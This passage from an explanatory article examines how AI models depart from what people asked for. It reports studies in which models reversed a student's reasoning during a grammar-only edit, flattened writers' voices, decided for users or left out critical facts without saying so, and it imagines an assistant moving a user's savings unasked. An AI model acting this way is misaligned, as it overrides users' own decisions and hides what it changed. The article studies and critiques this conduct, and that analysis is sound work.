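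If the assistant idealizes people when it reads their descriptions but not when it sees their choices, the next step is to check whether the descriptions leave something out. The tester can ask people to add what is missing, or have the assistant draft descriptions from their past choices for them to correct. If the errors persist even when a description states the unusual preference plainly and the person has approved it, the problem is probably in how the assistant reads the description.

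An assistant could get a perfect score by predicting what people do without knowing what they want, since people sometimes act on temptation or false beliefs. When either is likely, the held-out choices should be ones people have confirmed, such as the warranty decisions Hanna still stands by after learning the failure rate.

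## Carrying out instructions and editing text without changing what the person wanted

An assistant that predicts someone's choices well can still depart from what they wanted when it does the work. This is easiest to see in editing, because anyone can compare the original with the result.

### Essays that change their minds

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. A random 55 of them could use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, however they liked, and the other 45 had no AI help. About half of the 55 used the model lightly or not at all. The rest relied on it heavily, and their essays were 68.9 per cent more likely to take neither side than those written without AI. The increase is relative, so if 30 per cent of the unaided essays were neutral, about 51 per cent of the heavily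 assisted ones would be.

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the assisted essays failed to convey people's actual opinions. That may be true, but people chose how much to rely on the model, and someone with no firm view has more reason to let it write the essay. The study randomized only access to the model, so a fairer test would compare all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't. Heavy users rated their own essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people who wrote unaided. This is also worrying, because a developer who looked only at satisfaction would have missed the problem.

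In another experiment, the researchers used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had drafted in 2021 and revised after an expert's comments. They gave the same drafts and comments to three models, with instructions that ranged from a general revision to correcting only the grammar. To measure changes in meaning, they used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. The models' revisions moved the essays further and mostly in the same direction, and the shifts were substantial even when the models were told to correct only the grammar.

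A student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America is not ready for them. When asked to edit the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the *drawbacks* do not outweigh the *benefits*, and that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently enough to enjoy their advantages. The edit reversed the student's reason, removed "perhaps" and added a hope the student hadn't expressed, none of which was needed to correct the grammar.

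The average shift is harder to interpret than this example. An embedding changes when the wording does, so a model that replaces plain words with formal ones will seem to have changed the meaning. The expert's comments also covered claims and evidence, so a model told to fix the grammar may have been acting on those comments. But this is unlikely to be the main cause of the shift, because the comments made the models' edits less uniform.

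### Voice and meaning

More recent models have similar habits. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, each under three instructions, and measured 13 features of style, such as word length and use of contractions. The table gives the average size of the change in standard deviations, where 0.8 or more usually counts as large.

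| Instruction | Average change | Features that moved the same way as under the first instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the story, preserving its meaning | 1.11 | |
| Rewrite the story | 1.16 | 100% |
| Improve the story, preserving the author's voice and emotional tone | 0.76 | 85% |

When asked to improve the stories, the models used fewer contractions and first-person pronouns, a more varied vocabulary and two thirds more commas. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26 to 72 per cent. Asking the models to preserve the voice made the changes 32 per cent smaller but mostly didn't alter their direction. The request limited what the models added more than what they removed. It more than halved the increase in emotional words but reduced the loss of first-person pronouns by only 10 to 15 per cent.

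The rewritten stories kept most of their meaning. Their similarity to the originals averaged between 0.84 and 0.90, on a scale where identical texts score 1 and unrelated stories scored 0.22, and van Nuenen concludes that the models mainly changed the style. That seems right on average, but a similarity score would be poor at catching an error like the one in the student's essay, because two paragraphs that differ by a single "not" have almost all their words in common.

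Some of the rewrites also changed what the narrators said about themselves. In one story, the narrator loves keeping people happy and so sends a kind message to a worried-looking stranger online. Claude was asked to preserve the voice, but it turned this love into a "deep, almost instinctive need" and added that something inside the narrator had shifted. These changes made the story more literary, but they also made the narrator a somewhat different person.

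Extra commas and longer words are usually only habits of style. Someone who asks for help with a job application may want that polish, and nobody asked the 300 narrators whether they would have accepted the changes. A count of lost contractions therefore doesn't show how often a model replaced the writer's aim. Much better evidence of that is a change to the conclusion, the reasons, the writer's feelings or how sure the writer sounds. If the writer has asked to keep their voice, though, style is part of the aim, and lost contractions matter too.

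An editor can check for such changes by listing the claims in each version and how firmly the writer makes them. In the original, the student claims that the cons are at least as great as the perks and that America is perhaps not ready. The edited version doesn't match either claim. The editor should restore the original wording wherever the writer didn't ask for a change.

### Remembering too much about someone

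Assistants that store notes about their users can carry an assumption from one request into many others. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five inexpensive models on 100 everyday questions, changing only what the model remembered about the user. Twenty of the questions were about choices that depend on the user's priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. When the memory contained only facts about the user's situation, the models picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 0 to 3 per cent of answers.

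Cahyono then added the line "Prefers short, simple answers" to the memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite now chose for the user in 38 per cent of answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 33, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 15, GLM-5.3 Flash in 10 and GPT-6 Luna in 3. For example, when a parent asked whether to fly to Edinburgh or take the train with two young children, Gemini simply told them to take the train, though a parent who prefers short answers may still want to make the decision.

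The stored line also led the models to leave out things people needed to know. The share of Gemini's answers that omitted something critical rose from 16 to 64 per cent, and Haiku's from 4 to 14. Most of these answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Short answers could still include critical information. Gemini once told a user in 23 words where to put a petrol generator and how far to keep it from the house.

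The most effective remedy was to have the model, before it looked at the profile, list the one to three points the user most needed to know, and then write a simple answer that included them. In a test where the profile described an anxious person who liked brevity, and the user also asked to keep things simple, the rate at which DeepSeek chose for the user fell from 60 to 15 per cent, and Haiku's fell from 40 per cent to zero. The test used only 20 questions, and AI models both wrote the questions and judged the answers, but the remedy is easy to try.

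Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, studied stored preferences that have no bearing on the request. In their example, a user who likes strongly rhythmic music asks for something to fall asleep to, and the assistant recommends fast tracks. People recognised irrelevant preferences 86 per cent of the time, while four models, the newest of them GPT-5, did so 6 to 38 per cent of the time. When the preference should have determined the answer, three of the four were right in at least 82 per cent of cases. The models seem to have treated everything in memory as relevant.

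Discarding the memory would go too far, since past choices helped Claude choose lotteries for people. Feng and colleagues instead had the model consider how a user with a particular wish would have phrased the request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the profile alone makes this user nine times as likely to want a pounding track as a calm one. Someone who wants a pounding track might ask for "something to fall asleep to" in 1 request out of 100, and someone who wants a calm one in 30. The odds are then 9 × 1 to 1 × 30, which gives a probability of 9/39, or 23 per cent, that the user wants a pounding track. The request outweighs the profile because hardly anyone who wants a pounding track would phrase it that way. Feng and colleagues report that their method corrected about 80 per cent of the bad answers they had collected from a commercial assistant.

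### People who don't yet know what they want

An assistant can preserve someone's aim only if the person has one. *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone et al., 2026) argues that users often start without one. The title refers to the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fetch water and falls asleep, and the broom carries on until the room floods. Similarly, an assistant asked for an essay may write the whole thing while the person is still working out what they think. It then makes decisions the person hasn't made yet, and the finished draft influences what they go on to think.

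This suggests another explanation for the neutral essays about money and happiness. Some of the heavy users may have had no opinion for the model to overwrite and adopted whatever view was in the first draft. They would probably have been satisfied with the result then too.

Jo and colleagues want assistants to work out what stage the user has reached. Someone who has only a topic would get questions about their main idea, and someone with a full outline would get a draft. They haven't tested this proposal with users. An assistant that decides a user isn't ready for a draft is also making an assumption about that user, who may think best by editing someone else's draft. Jo and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism and point out that the same maths problem could come from a student who needs to learn or an engineer who just needs the answer.

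Their rule for deciding when to ask is easier to defend. The assistant weighs the expected harm of a wrong guess against the inconvenience of a question. Suppose a draft that argues the wrong position would waste 20 minutes of the user's time, and answering a question would take 2. If the assistant thinks its guess has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, the expected loss is 6 minutes, so it should ask. At 5 per cent the expected loss is 1 minute, so it should write the draft and state its assumption at the top.

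Asking which side to argue also lets a user with an opinion state it in a word, and shows a user without one that there is a decision to make.

### The published rules

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should interpret requests. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's constitution* that Claude should read instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally", respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make, and care about people's long-term well-being.

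Most requests fall somewhere between the enchanted broom, which was too literal, and the grammar edit that reversed the student's reason, which was too liberal, so the model has to use its judgement. If someone asks for a tighter essay, it isn't obvious whether cutting a whole paragraph is too liberal. The model also has to decide what to do when respecting a user's choice and caring about their long-term well-being lead to different answers.

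OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. Instructions are still usually the clearest signal of what people value. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines human agency.

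The revised text applies this to a user about to send an angry email. The model may point out that the user could regret it, but must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. This is a good rule for any interpreter who believes that people would want something more sensible if they thought longer.

OpenAI also addresses stored preferences. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which the model compares job offers using a priority the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours. The model may do this if it shows the user its assumption and lets them correct it. Cahyono's models mostly failed to meet these conditions when they left out the trade-offs.

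Another example is a user who has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake. Under OpenAI's rule, the model should check first, then order the cake if the user says they want it despite the earlier instruction. thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this. The rule protects users who have really changed their minds, but some users gave the instruction because they expected to change their minds, and the rule makes it less binding for them.

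The word "ordinarily" leaves the model to decide when other evidence about a person should outweigh the instruction. The model must also judge when a second thought is worth raising. The published rule describes only how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised text.

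### A holiday fund and a credit card

Suppose Nadia has $3,000 in a holiday fund that earns 4 per cent a year, and owes $3,000 on a credit card that charges 22 per cent. She tells her assistant, which can move money between her accounts, to leave the fund alone and pay only the interest on the card. Over a year she pays $660 in interest and earns $120, which leaves her $540 worse off than if she had used the fund to clear the debt.

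An assistant that assumes Nadia wants what a financial planner would recommend might use her holiday fund to pay off the card. She would save $540 a year but have no holiday fund. If she has promised to take her father to the coast in June, she would have to cancel or borrow again at 22 per cent. This may also be the first fund she has started and not spent. The assistant didn't ask about any of this or tell her about the payment, so Nadia may find out only when she tries to book.

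If Nadia knows the rates, the assistant is right to follow her instruction and say nothing. But suppose she has misread 22 per cent as 2.2. At 2.2 per cent, the debt would cost $66 a year while the fund earned $120, so keeping both would leave her $54 better off. Her instruction would make sense given what she believes, but if the assistant said nothing, she would lose $540 a year.

The assistant should do as she asked and state the cost once. It could write, "I've left the fund as it is. At current rates, keeping both costs you about $540 a year compared with paying off the card." This gives her what she needs to change her mind if she misread the rate, and takes only a few seconds to read if she wants the fund anyway.

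The assistant doesn't need to wait for Nadia's answer before doing the work, because she can reverse the arrangement whenever she likes and each day of delay costs her only about $1.50. If she had asked it to lock the $3,000 away for two years, it should have told her the cost and waited for her reply. It shouldn't repeat the warning every month, but another message would be worth sending if the card's rate rose to 29 per cent, because keeping both would then cost her $750 a year.

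Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* recommends showing people options they haven't considered. The assistant could tell Nadia that each $1,000 she moves from the fund to the card would save her $180 a year. Forethought also suggests gently pointing out biases as something anyone in the same position might face. That would be premature here, because the assistant has no evidence that Nadia is biased. Giving her the $540 figure will correct a mistake if she has made one, without implying that she has.

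If she replies that she knows what the fund costs and wants it anyway, the assistant can remember that she wants to keep this fund at this price. It shouldn't record that she is bad with money or that she doesn't want to hear about costs, because either note could distort its answers to later questions.

### Five steps for carrying out a request

The same approach works when no money is involved. Suppose Tomas asks an assistant to correct the grammar in a furious letter to his local council about a new fountain.

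1. Separate means from ends. Correct grammar is a means. Tomas's end is for the council to know that he hates the fountain, and how much. If the assistant can't tell whether something is a means or an end, it should leave it alone. He may have typed "HIDEOUS" in capitals on purpose.
2. Correct the facts. The letter gives the date of the council's vote as Thursday, but the agenda gives it as Tuesday. The assistant should tell Tomas. He asked only for a grammar check, so it should leave the date for him to change.
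3. Keep odd ends. Tomas wants the council to replace the fountain with a statue of a goose. The assistant may suspect that a bench would stand a better chance, but he didn't ask what would persuade the council, so the goose stays. If the assistant has evidence that the goose is a mistake, it can use the procedure for sorting odd choices that Hanna's warranties illustrated.
4. Ask when the answer would change the work. One sentence could mean either that Tomas would accept a smaller fountain or that he wouldn't. The assistant can't correct it without knowing which he means, so it should ask. It needn't ask whether he prefers "Dear Sir" or "Dear Councillor".
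5. Report every departure. If the assistant softens an insult because the council refuses abusive letters, it should show Tomas the old and new wording and explain why. A note about "minor improvements" wouldn't tell him enough to object.

The last step also limits the others. An assistant that has made too many departures to list has probably stopped doing what Tomas asked.

### Testing with paired requests

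A developer or buyer can test an assistant with pairs of requests that differ only in how conventional the wish is. One request might ask for a plan for a birthday dinner for eight with roast chicken as the main course, and the other might ask for the same dinner with breakfast cereal instead. The two wishes should be equally clear, safe and easy to carry out, and the odd one shouldn't cost more, so that the assistant has no good reason to treat them differently. Cahyono's experiment similarly kept the question the same and changed only the memory.

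The tester runs each request in a new conversation and scores every result on whether the person got what they asked for, how many changes the assistant made without being asked, how many of those changes it reported, and how many objections it raised. It helps to write down in advance what would count as carrying out each wish, because a judge who finds a request for cereal ridiculous might otherwise give the assistant credit for adding a chicken.

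Suppose the tester runs 100 pairs and gets these results:

| | Odd wish carried out | Odd wish changed |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional wish carried out | 79 | 17 |
| Conventional wish changed | 2 | 2 |

The assistant carried out 96 conventional wishes and 81 odd ones. The most informative pairs are the 19 in which it carried out one wish and changed the other. In 17 of these, it changed the odd wish. If it had treated odd and conventional wishes alike, the split should have been roughly even, and one this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests.

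A lack of skill could also cause this gap, since the assistant has probably seen far more menus with chicken than with cereal. To distinguish the two causes, the tester can look at how the odd requests failed. If the assistant forgot the milk or planned for six guests, it was probably just bad at an unfamiliar task. If it served the cereal as a starter and followed it with roast chicken, it replaced the wish with a more conventional one.

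For editing, a tester could make a separate pair of essays of similar quality, one supporting self-driving cars and one opposing them, put the same grammatical errors in both and ask for a grammar edit. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the models' edits tended to move essays towards supporting the cars, so the opposing essay is the one to check for changed conclusions and missing doubts.

An assistant that never points out mistakes could do perfectly on all these pairs, so the tester should add some in which both requests contain the same factual mistake, such as a dinner planned for a date when the venue is closed. The assistant should point out the closure both times, then plan the chicken or the cereal for whichever date the person chooses.
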